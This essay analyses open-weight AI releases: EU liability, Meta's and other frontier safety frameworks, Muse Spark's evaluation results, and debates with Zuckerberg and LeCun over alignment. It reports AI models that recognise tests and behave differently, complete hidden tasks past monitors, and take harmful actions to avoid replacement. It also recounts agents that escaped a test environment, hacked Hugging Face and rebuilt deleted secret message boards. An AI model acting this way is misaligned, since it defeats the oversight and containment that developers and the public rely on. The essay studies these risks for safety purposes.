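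Alder's position is just as uncertain. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Alder is a company and may well publish Heron to attract customers to its paid service. It isn't clear whether that makes the free release commercial, or whether weights without training data count as open-source software. Even if Alder is liable in principle for a defective component, somebody would have to show that the defect was in Heron before the retailer changed it. That would take tests of the model before and after fine-tuning, which the AI Act didn't require the retailer to run.

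If the bot had instead promised a refund that the retailer refused to pay, the directive wouldn't apply, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. The customer would have to rely on national contract and consumer law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that commercial distributors of open-weight models should bear a proportionate share of the liability for foreseeable harms. That could let the injured customer sue someone besides the retailer, and would give distributors a reason to ask for test results before they pass a model on. "Proportionate" would still need a definition, and the heating retailer was best placed to foresee that its bot would give advice about gas.

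## Which risks do open-weight developers now assess before release?

The AI Act did not require Alder to test whether Heron could help someone cause a catastrophe, because Heron was too small. Developers of larger models often test for this before they publish weights, mostly under rules they wrote themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks are good evidence of how much responsibility open-weight developers have taken back, because a developer that tests for a risk and is prepared to cancel a release over it has not left that risk to whoever downloads the model.

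### Meta's two frameworks

In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the Frontier AI Framework that Meta (2025) had published fourteen months earlier. In both, Meta first lists catastrophes it wants to prevent, then works out how an AI model might help bring each one about. It calls each such path a threat scenario and tests how much its own model would help. It then assigns the model to one of three risk levels.

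| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate risk | "Release" | "Deploy" |
| Main test | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Could it "substantially contribute" to one? |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |

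Meta's new labels relax its rules somewhat. In 2025 a model that gave significant help with a threat scenario fell under "Do not release", while Meta would now deploy it if safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. But Meta already planned in 2025 to reduce the risk of such a model to moderate levels, and "Stop development" meant a pause until it found adequate safeguards. A model with good enough safeguards could probably have been released under either version. The new wording mainly makes it easier for people inside the company to treat release as the normal outcome.

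It became easier, however, for a model to be rated a critical risk. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. Hardly any model could meet this condition while a rival offered something similar. The new wording, "substantially contribute", requires only that the model be a material factor, though one part of the new definition of critical risk still uses "uniquely enable".

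Meta also changed its baseline. Both versions cover only catastrophes that people could not already cause with existing tools, but Meta now specifies existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Otherwise, a developer could justify releasing each new model by arguing that the previous one already made the same catastrophe possible.

In the new version, two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the risk level and approve the release. Meta also promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier model it releases, with test results and the reasons for its decision. Outsiders can use the report to check Meta's reasoning, but they have no say in the decision.

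### How Meta tests for loss of control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have significant effects on the world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. It looks at two controls that many routes to disaster would have to get past, rather than trying to list the disasters themselves, many of which are hard to foresee. It treats the failure of either control as a catastrophic outcome.

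One of these controls is testing before deployment. It could fail if AI speeds up AI research so much that new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them, or if models behave differently in tests than in use. The other control is monitoring the model while it runs. This could fail if the model disables the monitoring software, or learns to keep its outputs looking acceptable while pursuing something else.

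Meta tests for these failures in two stages, starting with fairly simple "capability checkpoints". A model reaches the best-known checkpoint if it can consistently complete software tasks on its own that would take a professional two hours or more. Other checkpoints concern whether a model can deliberately underperform on chosen tests when told to, and whether it can carry out a hidden side task without doing its main task noticeably worse. Meta rates a model "moderate or lower" if it reaches none of the checkpoints, and otherwise gives it harder tests, such as research work typical of a senior engineer at Meta.

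Models that reach a checkpoint must also show acceptable behaviour. Meta's two example pass marks are at least 40% on MASK and at most 50% on "Agent Misalignment". MASK measures whether a model stays honest under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. "Agent Misalignment" has the model carry out a task as an agent and measures how often it does something harmful to reach its goal or avoid being replaced.

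These marks are generous, because a model could take the harmful action in half the scenarios and still pass. The scenarios are designed to elicit the harmful action, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. Meta also calls the marks illustrative and expects to revise them. But two of the three rival models that Meta tested in spring 2026 scored 0% on the second test, so a much stricter mark was achievable.

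Meta doesn't yet test for the problem that scalable alignment research addresses. It lists as an emerging risk that people may give up oversight because a model's outputs exceed their capacity to supervise it. It also mentions that people who rely on AI for supervision may lose the ability to do it themselves. Meta says it needs more research before it can measure either risk. It therefore accepts the problem as one for developers to investigate, but people's inability to check a model's work is not currently a reason for the model to fail Meta's assessment.

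### What changes when the weights will be public

Meta announced its new framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and said that the same standards apply to open models, closed models and models it offers through a programming interface. The tests differ, though, because Meta considers what attackers can do to each kind of model. Someone attacking a closed model can only send it messages, however cleverly worded, while someone attacking an open-weight model can also train it further.

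Meta therefore commits to training a model in the dangerous field before releasing its weights, to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. It may also test a version that never refuses. The 2025 framework concentrated on tools that an attacker might add to a model, which matter for closed models as well.

Meta also promises to update a model's preparedness report when circumstances change the model's risk, and gives the move from closed to open release as an example. This is sensible because the original report on a closed model describes the model with Meta's filters and monitoring in place, and these don't come with downloaded weights.

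If Meta rates a model as high risk before safeguards, it has to show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. One of its examples is a model that responds safely to at least 80% of a set of dangerous biology requests, and to at least 40% when attackers use a typical range of tricks. A hosted model can combine such refusals with account monitoring, but an open-weight model has only the refusals, which under Meta's rules have to hold up against someone who can retrain the model. Whether any refusal can do that is contested, so a high-risk model should be very hard to release openly under this framework.

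### Muse Spark, from closed to open

Meta's Muse Spark is the most important test of these rules so far. Meta launched it in April 2026 as a closed model inside its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model's chemical and biological weapons risk as high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them. The safeguards included refusals, detection of people who persistently tried to misuse the model, and monitoring of suspicious behaviour over long periods.

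In July Meta released version 1.1 to outside developers through a programming interface. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) kept the high rating for chemical and biological risk and stated that Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity. The model's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 65.4% to 92.9% in three months. Meta again rated the risk as moderate or lower with its safeguards in place.

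Its results for loss of control were as follows.

| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that take a person over an hour | 42.9% | 24 of 42 (57%) |
| Research tasks on which it beat published human results | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| MASK (higher is better) | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Completed a main task and a hidden task, no monitor | 36.2% | 45.2% |
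| The same, with a monitor reading its reasoning | Under 2% | 6.8% |
| Meta's rating | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta adapted the two-hour checkpoint by using coding tasks that take a person more than one hour and setting the threshold at a success rate of about 50%. This is cautious, because a model that fails half of the one-hour tasks would presumably do worse on two-hour ones. But the sample is small. The April score is equivalent to 18 of 42 tasks, and a model with a true success rate of 50% would score that low or lower about one time in five, so Meta could easily have sent the first Muse Spark on to the harder tests as well.

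Version 1.1 passed the mark, so Meta tested it further. The company concluded that the model could not reliably do AI research over long periods, because it beat human experts on only a minority of research tasks and did so inconsistently. This conclusion seems reasonable. But Meta had already run the same research benchmark on the first model, so passing the mark led to less additional scrutiny than one might expect from the framework.

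The fall in Agentic Misalignment from 47.7% to 1.1% is unreliable evidence of improvement, because version 1.1 remarked in about 79% of the runs that it was probably in a test. Meta found that the model behaved significantly differently in those runs, though it reported that harmful actions remained rare. In April, Meta had already reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found the highest rate of test awareness it had ever observed. Meta also admitted that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make an entire evaluation look credible. Its public announcement was more confident, stating that the evaluations "confirm" that Muse Spark lacked the autonomy to pose these risks.

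The last two test results in the table matter most for open release, because a downloaded model runs without a monitor unless the user sets one up. Version 1.1 completed both its assigned task and a hidden one 45.2% of the time without a monitor, compared with 6.8% with one. The higher rate is still below the 60% that Meta treats as a warning sign.

Filters make an even bigger difference to misuse. In April, Meta tested requests for help with social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access). Muse Spark complied with 68.8% of the requests without system-level safeguards, while the Meta AI assistant, which has them, complied with less than 0.5%. A downstream developer can therefore learn very little about the model without those safeguards from the hosted product's rating.

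By August Meta was planning to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, and on 15 October 2026 it released them as Muse Spark Open. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), published by PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that many developers use to train models, announced that the release came with software support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. People could therefore start retraining the model that day.

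Under Meta's rules, a model counts as frontier AI if it is probably at least as advanced as one that, without safeguards, could already contribute to a catastrophe. Muse Spark Open almost certainly qualifies, because Meta rated both of its closed predecessors as high risk before safeguards. It should therefore have its own preparedness report. Meta published safety results in the model card, but it is unclear whether it also issued a full report. The April and July reports can't substitute for one, because they cover hosted systems. Any such report would mainly need to explain how Meta reduced the risk to moderate without account monitoring, and whether the risk stays moderate after someone retrains the model.

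### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI had faced the same question a year earlier with gpt-oss. To learn what a skilled and well-funded attacker could do with the weights, its researchers trained away the model's refusals and then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes the work.

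The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of capability in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than the open-weight models already available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This design's main strength is that the result doesn't depend on any safeguard. If the model isn't dangerous enough to be a concern even after a determined attempt to make it dangerous, it hardly matters that people can remove its refusals. Tse and colleagues now recommend that developers treat such tests as a necessary step before releasing a frontier model's weights.

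The "worst case" was only the worst that one team could produce in the summer of 2025. Attackers can keep working on the same weights for years, with better training methods and better tools to connect to the model. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having set its "High" threshold correctly. The researchers studied misuse by making the model more useful to an attacker, which doesn't show whether it might escape the control of someone who meant no harm.

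### Measuring the risk a release adds

OpenAI's comparison with existing open-weight models is an example of marginal risk analysis, which assesses the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. If five equally capable models are available for download, withholding a sixth protects almost nobody. This analysis is useful because it stops developers and governments from blaming a model for things people could do with a search engine.

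Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much testing a release needs. They recommend the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, standardised tests for those that match them, and simpler tests for those well below them. This seems proportionate, and it spares small developers requirements they couldn't meet. They also point out that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives, so developers often claim low marginal risk with little evidence.

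The weakness of assessing marginal risk is that small increases accumulate. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the one before. The tenth is then 63% more useful than the model available at the start. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. It isn't obvious which developer should stop when the total risk becomes too high, since each added only a little.

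Meta's new baseline partly avoids this problem because it covers what people could already do without general-purpose AI. But Meta also describes experiments that compare people using the new model with a control group that may use existing AI models, which again measures marginal risk. Both comparisons are informative, though a developer that reports only the marginal risk can make almost any release look harmless.

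### Three zones and a staged release

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework in November 2026 for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models. It is the most detailed attempt so far to adapt a frontier safety framework to open weights. Most such frameworks assume that the developer can limit access, watch for misuse and withdraw a model. Tse and colleagues go through the process step by step to replace the parts that rely on those abilities.

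They consider four things together: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do without safeguards, and how well society could withstand the harm. Open release makes the first two harder to predict. It also gives access to everyone from casual users to well-funded teams, and a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. A capability that would be acceptable in a hosted model may therefore be unacceptable in an open-weight one. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

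| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, or only to approved users |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release |

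The condition for green is demanding, because the developer has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. But the framework gives no formula for combining the four factors. Tse and colleagues call for a holistic judgement and accept that organisations will reach different conclusions about the same model, so a company that badly wants to publish could probably justify green.

Tse and colleagues' example of the yellow approach is GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in the summer of 2026. Z.AI cited the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, and first let vetted security partners test it under controlled conditions. It then widened access and offered the model through a programming interface. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparing for the release. Tse and colleagues also list *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026),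 by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, among their sources for staged release. Staged release lets developers and defenders watch how people use a model at each step.

Staging a release gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers get the model, and it lets the developer stop if something goes wrong. But once the weights are out, a staged release is as irreversible as a sudden one. If GLM-5.3 was too risky to publish at the start, something must have changed by the end, such as tests giving reassuring results or defenders fixing the software that the model could attack. Otherwise the stages only delayed the harm. A developer that stages a release should therefore state in advance what it would need to see before publishing the weights, and what would make it keep them closed.

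### Do open weights make loss of control worse?

Meta's framework and the one from Concordia AI and Z.AI seem to disagree about loss of control. Meta tests for it and thinks it may occur "with similar probability with any type of deployment, including internal deployment". In the other framework, Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse.

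The two positions are closer than they look. If loss of control is about as likely with an open model as with a closed one, open release doesn't add to the risk. Meta concludes that it should test every frontier model for loss of control. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk doesn't belong in their document, which covers the particular dangers of open weights and is a companion to a general framework. But they also adopt that framework's red lines, which include loss of control, so a developer following their advice would suspend a release if the model crossed that line.

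Neither framework supports leaving the risk of loss of control to downstream developers. Meta runs its tests before release, and its own executives act on the results. The other framework also requires the developer to decide before anyone downloads the model.

There is a decent case for leaving loss of control off the list. Loss of control could begin inside a company, with a model that nobody outside has used, and companies often keep their most capable models closed. Open weights also help people study the problem, since some research on alignment and the inner workings of models requires direct access to them. Tse and colleagues promise to add loss of control if new evidence shows that open release amplifies it.

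However, that evidence may be slow to arrive. According to the same framework, developers of open-weight models can't observe how people use them, and methods for monitoring them after release are underdeveloped. If a downloaded model deceived the people running it, the developer would probably never find out, so a lack of reported cases is weak evidence that open release is safe in this respect.

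The framework also includes, under other names, two risks very close to what Meta tests for as loss of control. Tse and colleagues list the ability to game monitoring after deployment among the flaws that can spread from one base model to many applications. They also want developers to disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning, because a model might form a harmful intention while its visible answers stay acceptable.

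The more serious objection is that open release probably makes a loss of control harder to end, even if it doesn't make one more likely to begin. Meta's definition of control includes the ability to modify, contain and shut down a system. If a hosted model began to deceive its users, the company hosting it could switch it off everywhere at once, but Alder could not do that with Heron. Each clinic could still switch off its own copy, and a fault in one clinic's software is hardly a catastrophe. But every clinic would have to notice the problem and act on it, and some copies would belong to people who didn't care.

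Tse and colleagues recommend lower misuse thresholds for open-weight models, largely because nobody can monitor or withdraw the models. Applying a lower threshold to loss of control as well would be more consistent than waiting for evidence that the developer will struggle to collect.

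## Does giving everyone powerful AI make scalable alignment research unnecessary?

Meta's framework requires the developer to test for loss of control before release, but Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, puts more weight on wide distribution. He argues in his essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026) that people will be safe from AI systems more capable than they are mainly because everybody will have one. If he is right, research on how to supervise such systems might seem unnecessary.

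### The argument in Zuckerberg's essay

The essay also covers jobs, data centres and competition with China. The part about alignment comes down to five premises.

1. People's values conflict, so no single system can be aligned with all of them. A lone superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others'.
2. Safety comes from a balance of power. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, and they can keep doing so if all of them have superintelligence.
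3. An agent should therefore share the goals and values of its user, within legal and safety limits, instead of those of the company that made it.
4. People won't trust agents with sensitive tasks if the agents act against their interests. So if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, developers must have solved alignment to individuals.
5. Agents aligned to individuals, in the hands of billions of people, are enough to maintain the balance of power and so keep people safe.

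Zuckerberg writes that "solving alignment is required" before billions of people will adopt personal agents, and that Meta will focus on it heavily. His essay therefore doesn't support the claim that alignment research is unnecessary. But he does redefine the task, because he wants a very large number of agents, each loyal to one person, instead of a single benevolent superintelligence.

Still, the fourth premise seems to imply that ordinary competition for customers will lead labs to do the alignment work. Zuckerberg (2026) soon said this more directly in a September post on X, arguing that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind.

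The essay is about access to AI in general, and open weights are only one way to provide it. Zuckerberg also plans free hosted agents for billions of people. He supports open release as a way to counter centralisation, but promises only "some" open models. He was already cautious in a public letter of July 2025, where he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* singled out that line for praise in an otherwise scathing review.

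### Whose goals, and whether the agent pursues them

The first premise is true. Suppose a pet insurer and a clinic disagree about whether a fourteen-year-old dog should have surgery. Alder can't train Heron to satisfy both. If each has its own agent, they can at least argue on equal terms. But each also needs an agent that pursues the goal its owner chose. If the insurer's agent has learned to produce cost estimates that only look careful, the insurer has a problem unrelated to the clinic's values.

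Scalable alignment research is about this second problem. Its methods test whether a system is doing a task well, whoever set the task. The first premise is a good argument against trying to write down humanity's values once and build them into a single machine, but none of these methods depends on doing that.

The third premise probably makes the research more necessary. A company that supervises a model can hire specialists, compare thousands of outputs and study the model's internal workings. The supervisor of a personal agent is its user, who may have ten minutes in the evening to review what it did. Zuckerberg describes superintelligence as "beyond human capacity", so each user would be overseeing something more capable than themselves.

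The company's values also still shape the agent, because someone has to decide where the legal and safety limits are and train the agent to keep to them when its user objects. Austin (2026), who was Meta's vice president for civil rights until 2025, asks in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* what happens if people value bullying or misinformation, or want help planning the oppression of whole communities. Zuckerberg's own example is much milder. A leading model refused to help write a school's letter to prospective parents because it treated standardised testing as unethical. Most people would probably want a model to help with that letter but refuse to plan harassment. An agent that makes this distinction is loyal to its user except where its maker has decided otherwise.

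### What billions of users can notice

The fourth premise would hold if people adopted only aligned agents, but an agent only has to seem trustworthy to be adopted. Builders used asbestos for decades, and its popularity wasn't evidence that it was safe, because the diseases it causes take so long to appear. Some faults are even pleasant to users, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

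Wide use does reveal many faults. A user will notice an agent that books the wrong flight, and the school would have noticed at once the refusal to write its letter. Developers also have a commercial incentive to fix such faults, and Zuckerberg says Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. Competition for customers may well do more to fix faults like these than a research programme would.

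Users can judge an AI's work only if they can check it. Suppose an agent manages someone's retirement savings and has learned to favour investments that look good in quarterly summaries. The user might not find out for thirty years, or ever, since a poor result could also be bad luck. Scalable alignment research is meant for cases like this, and having more users doesn't help if none of them can tell a good plan from a bad one.

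Rare faults are hard for individuals to detect, even when each occurrence is visible. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one task out of every 100,000, and each user gives it ten tasks a day. A typical user would see the fault about once in 27 years. With a billion users it would happen 100,000 times a day, but to each person it would look like a one-off mistake. Somebody has to collect the reports and recognise the pattern.

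Zuckerberg's privacy plans make that harder. He wants a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what people do with their agents. There are good reasons to want this, and people who run open-weight models at home already have it. But then nobody can count the failures unless users report them, and users can report only the failures they recognise. In his September post, Zuckerberg also called for more independent evaluators, who could help, but they would have the same difficulty with work they can't check themselves.

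### When rival agents check one another

A user who can't check an agent might ask a second agent to do it. This idea is the most promising part of Zuckerberg's essay, and he illustrates it with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong, but Zuckerberg expects trials would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

In his example, two AI lawyers, each more capable than any person, argue opposite sides, and presumably a human judge decides. This closely resembles debate, the oversight method described earlier. Researchers have not yet established whether the truthful side usually wins when the judge is much less capable than both advocates. If it doesn't, the judge might hear two brilliant arguments and have no way to choose between them. The balance of power argument therefore depends on a result that alignment researchers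 don't yet have.

Rival agents also have to differ in their faults. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of containing the same hidden fault, such as a tendency to approve insecure code. If five teams built them entirely independently, the chance that all five have the fault is 0.1^5, or 0.001%. If all five are derivatives of one base model, and the fault survives fine-tuning, they either all have it or all lack it, so the chance that all five have it is 10%, ten thousand times as high.

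| How the five models are related | All five have the fault | At least one has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.001% | 41% |
| A tenth of each model's risk comes from a shared source | About 1% | 39% |
| All derived from one base model | 10% | 10% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and real models lie somewhere between the first row and the last. The middle row shows that even a little sharing removes most of the protection. If a common source accounts for just one percentage point of each model's ten, the chance that no sound model is left is about a thousand times what it would be with full independence. The last column shows a drawback of variety. With five independent models, at least one is quite likely to be faulty, so the other four have to be able to spot and contain it.

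Open release lets many more organisations build models, but it also encourages them to build on the same few. In the Hugging Face data described earlier, the restricted models at the start of a chain had about 70 descendants each. Models with no common ancestor can also share faults, because developers use similar data and methods and because human raters tend to reward answers that look right.

Zuckerberg would like several frontier labs to build models with different values, so that the models can check each other. That would help with some disagreements, but models with different values can still miss the same problems. He also says American open-source developers need distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation probably spreads some faults along with abilities, so his support for it works against his plan to have models check each other.

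Agents may also cooperate when people expect them to compete. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the agents had set up secret message boards to coordinate the escape, and rebuilt them after OpenAI found and deleted them. These agents all belonged to one company, and agents working for rival users might have less reason to help one another. But the incident is decent evidence that having many agents isn't enough to produce checks and balances.

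A balance of power probably works best against misuse in fields where defenders can keep up. Zuckerberg's example is cybersecurity, where widely available AI can repair weaknesses as well as exploit them, and where companies dealing with the Hugging Face incident used open models to fix their own. It works less well against engineered diseases, because a vaccine takes longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Zuckerberg would limit access to dangerous materials and speed up the development of treatments, and would change strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Platformer objects that he doesn't explain how this would work if the first example were a catastrophe.

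### AI that improves itself

Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable, poses the greatest difficulty for the essay's argument. Zuckerberg thinks any lab that doesn't put substantial computing power into it will fall behind. He also recognizes that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity, and could then use a fraction of the world's computers to outmatch everyone else combined. Such a system would be the singular superintelligence that his plan is meant to prevent.

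He adds that such a system is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". This concession is surprising and perhaps unnecessary, since a system could in principle improve itself in pursuit of goals that people gave it. But if he is right, the third premise doesn't apply to the most capable systems, which would pursue their own goals even if everyone's personal agent served its user.

His main answer is that Meta, other labs and cloud companies should build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while still committing "the significant majority" of it to people's own goals. This doesn't obviously work if, by his own figure, a self-improving system gets 100 times as much out of the same computing power. If people's agents had 90% of all computing power and such a system had 10%, the system's share would be worth 1,000 units against their 90. The two sides would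 be equal only if the system had about 1%.

One reasonable reply is that the labs would presumably use the system's inventions to make everybody's agents more efficient too, which would return the ratio to 90 to 10. But this depends on the system handing over its best inventions, and on people being able to tell that the inventions do only what they appear to do. A new training method from a system that pursues its own goals is very hard to check. If it contained a hidden flaw and every lab adopted it, all the agents meant to check one another would have the flaw, as in the last row of the table.

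Zuckerberg also wants labs to observe a self-improving system's objectives carefully, and to coordinate if they see any sign of harmful behaviour. They would need methods for identifying the objectives of a system more capable than they are. So his safety plan requires scalable alignment research, although he doesn't use the term.

Coordination may also be hard to arrange. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg distanced himself from the idea and said each lab could act for itself, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports. He might answer that he would coordinate once there was evidence of harm, while Amodei wants to do so in advance. But if a lab that holds back falls behind, as Zuckerberg argues in the essay, the pledge to reserve most computing power for people is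 safe only if rivals also make and keep it.

### LeCun's case that safety is ordinary engineering

Yann LeCun is optimistic for a different reason, which doesn't depend on who has AI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He thinks engineers can make AI safe in much the same way they made aircraft safe.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun envisions a system with a world model that predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. Given a goal, the system would search for a series of actions whose predicted result meets it. Language models, he says, mostly produce their output piece by piece without such a search. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects engineers to build guardrails into these objective-driven systems, which would make them safe by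 construction. A veterinary agent of this type, for example, would reject any plan in which it predicted a fatal dose.

LeCun still holds this view. He called the recent incidents with rogue agents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed test environments (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Later that month, he said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that a system able to dominate humanity couldn't appear suddenly, because AI advances gradually in many fields.

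He is less confident about the agents now in use. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost none of them can predict the results of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. He claims that a better design would be safe, but developers of open-weight models are mostly releasing models without that design.

The design has two weak points. One is that the guardrails work only if the predictions are right. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory, or the way it evaluates plans. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use predicted consequences to screen an agent's actions. Giving the predictions a larger role didn't steadily improve safety. The strictest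 guardrails sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and settings, and the agents could complete fewer tasks. The tests used language model agents with predictions added, so they are only indirect evidence about LeCun's design.

The other weak point is that somebody has to specify what counts as harm, and the system has to recognise it. This is manageable for a maximum dose of sedative, but much harder for "don't mislead the client" when the client can't follow the work. LeCun says in the conversation that developers can run a program or check a proof automatically, but more often need a person to judge whether an answer was good. He adds that having experts supply answers gets extremely expensive as the range of questions grows. He offers both points as criticisms of language models, but they are also reasons to do scalable alignment research.

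LeCun expects scientists to direct AI systems as a professor directs doctoral students, some of whom may be cleverer than the professor. "We will still be their boss," he says. The comparison is partly fair, but a professor can usually read a student's thesis, and other specialists can check it. It is less clear what being the boss would mean if nobody could follow the AI systems' work.

LeCun's account of the July incident is also open to doubt. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That may be true of the test task, but OpenAI had deleted the message boards and hadn't asked the agents to rebuild them. Stronger containment would have helped, as he says, and so would agents that kept to the limits their developer intended.

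Even if he is right that safety is ordinary engineering, alignment research is still necessary, though his argument gives a reason to expect it to succeed. Aircraft became safe because manufacturers, regulators and crash investigators did an enormous amount of work, which was not left to passengers. This suggests that most of the work of alignment belongs with whoever designs the system.

### The critics, and the danger of concentrated control

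Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks that handing out superintelligence doesn't address the main danger (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and he asks why Meta or anyone else would be able to control something far more capable if developers can't keep today's models within bounds. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development and steer it towards tools that people can control.

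The incidents don't prove that control is impossible. Developers may simply have been careless, as LeCun believes, and could do better. But Aguirre doesn't need to show that it is impossible. Zuckerberg's plan is to distribute these systems widely and let people's competing interests correct what goes wrong, which is a reasonable approach to mistakes that society can recover from. It is a bad approach to a loss of control that nobody can reverse, and open weights make reversal harder. Platformer makes a related complaint, that Zuckerberg turns safety into a question of who has power over AI when it should also be about whether anyone does. (The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's rivals.)

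Zuckerberg has a strong reply, which is that centralised control of AI is itself dangerous. He told an interviewer that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks others raise, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*. In the essay he describes the most dangerous scenario as one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Alignment research doesn't remove that danger and could make it worse, because a system that reliably carries out its owner's intentions is frightening if the owner is a dictator or a company that answers to nobody. A pause would also give a great deal of power to whoever enforced it and decided when it ended. Platformer, despite its criticism, agrees that concentrated control of AI is terrifying.

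There are two dangers, and reducing one may not reduce the other. Distribution affects who gives the instructions, while alignment research is about whether the system follows them as the person meant. If nobody can make systems do that, giving everyone an agent doesn't give everyone power, because the agents may not be acting for them.

Zuckerberg's plan also might not spread power very far. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, points out that Meta is one of five companies that own two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, objects that a balance of power among a system's users differs from a balance of power over the system itself. According to Shimabukuro (2026), he argues that this difference matters if every personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure and under Meta's licences.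 Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. He wants as much competition as possible.

Open weights address Goertzel's objection better than hosted agents do, since Meta doesn't control the downloaded copies. But a user with a private copy still needs a way to know whether the agent is serving them. If the only assurance comes from Meta, they still depend on the company that the private copy was supposed to make them independent of. People who want AI to spread power therefore have their own reason to want scalable alignment research, with much of it done in public by organisations that don't sell the agents.

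## Does it make sense to align a model that anyone can retrain?

Someone with a private copy of a model can also retrain it, which is the basis for the second verdict, that open release makes alignment research incoherent. The argument is that aligning a model changes its weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can change them again. Alder can train Heron to be honest and to refuse to help poisoners, but a month later there may be a thousand versions of Heron, and other people may have trained some of them to lie. If aligning a system means making it behave in certain ways in the world, then Alder has aligned only the copy on its own disk, and the money it spent on alignment was wasted.

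The facts in this argument are right, and OpenAI said much the same about gpt-oss when it released the weights. The conclusion is harder to judge because it depends on how much retraining it takes to undo a protection, which researchers have measured, and on what the protection was for.

### "AI safety is not a model property"

A better-known argument reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it and for what.

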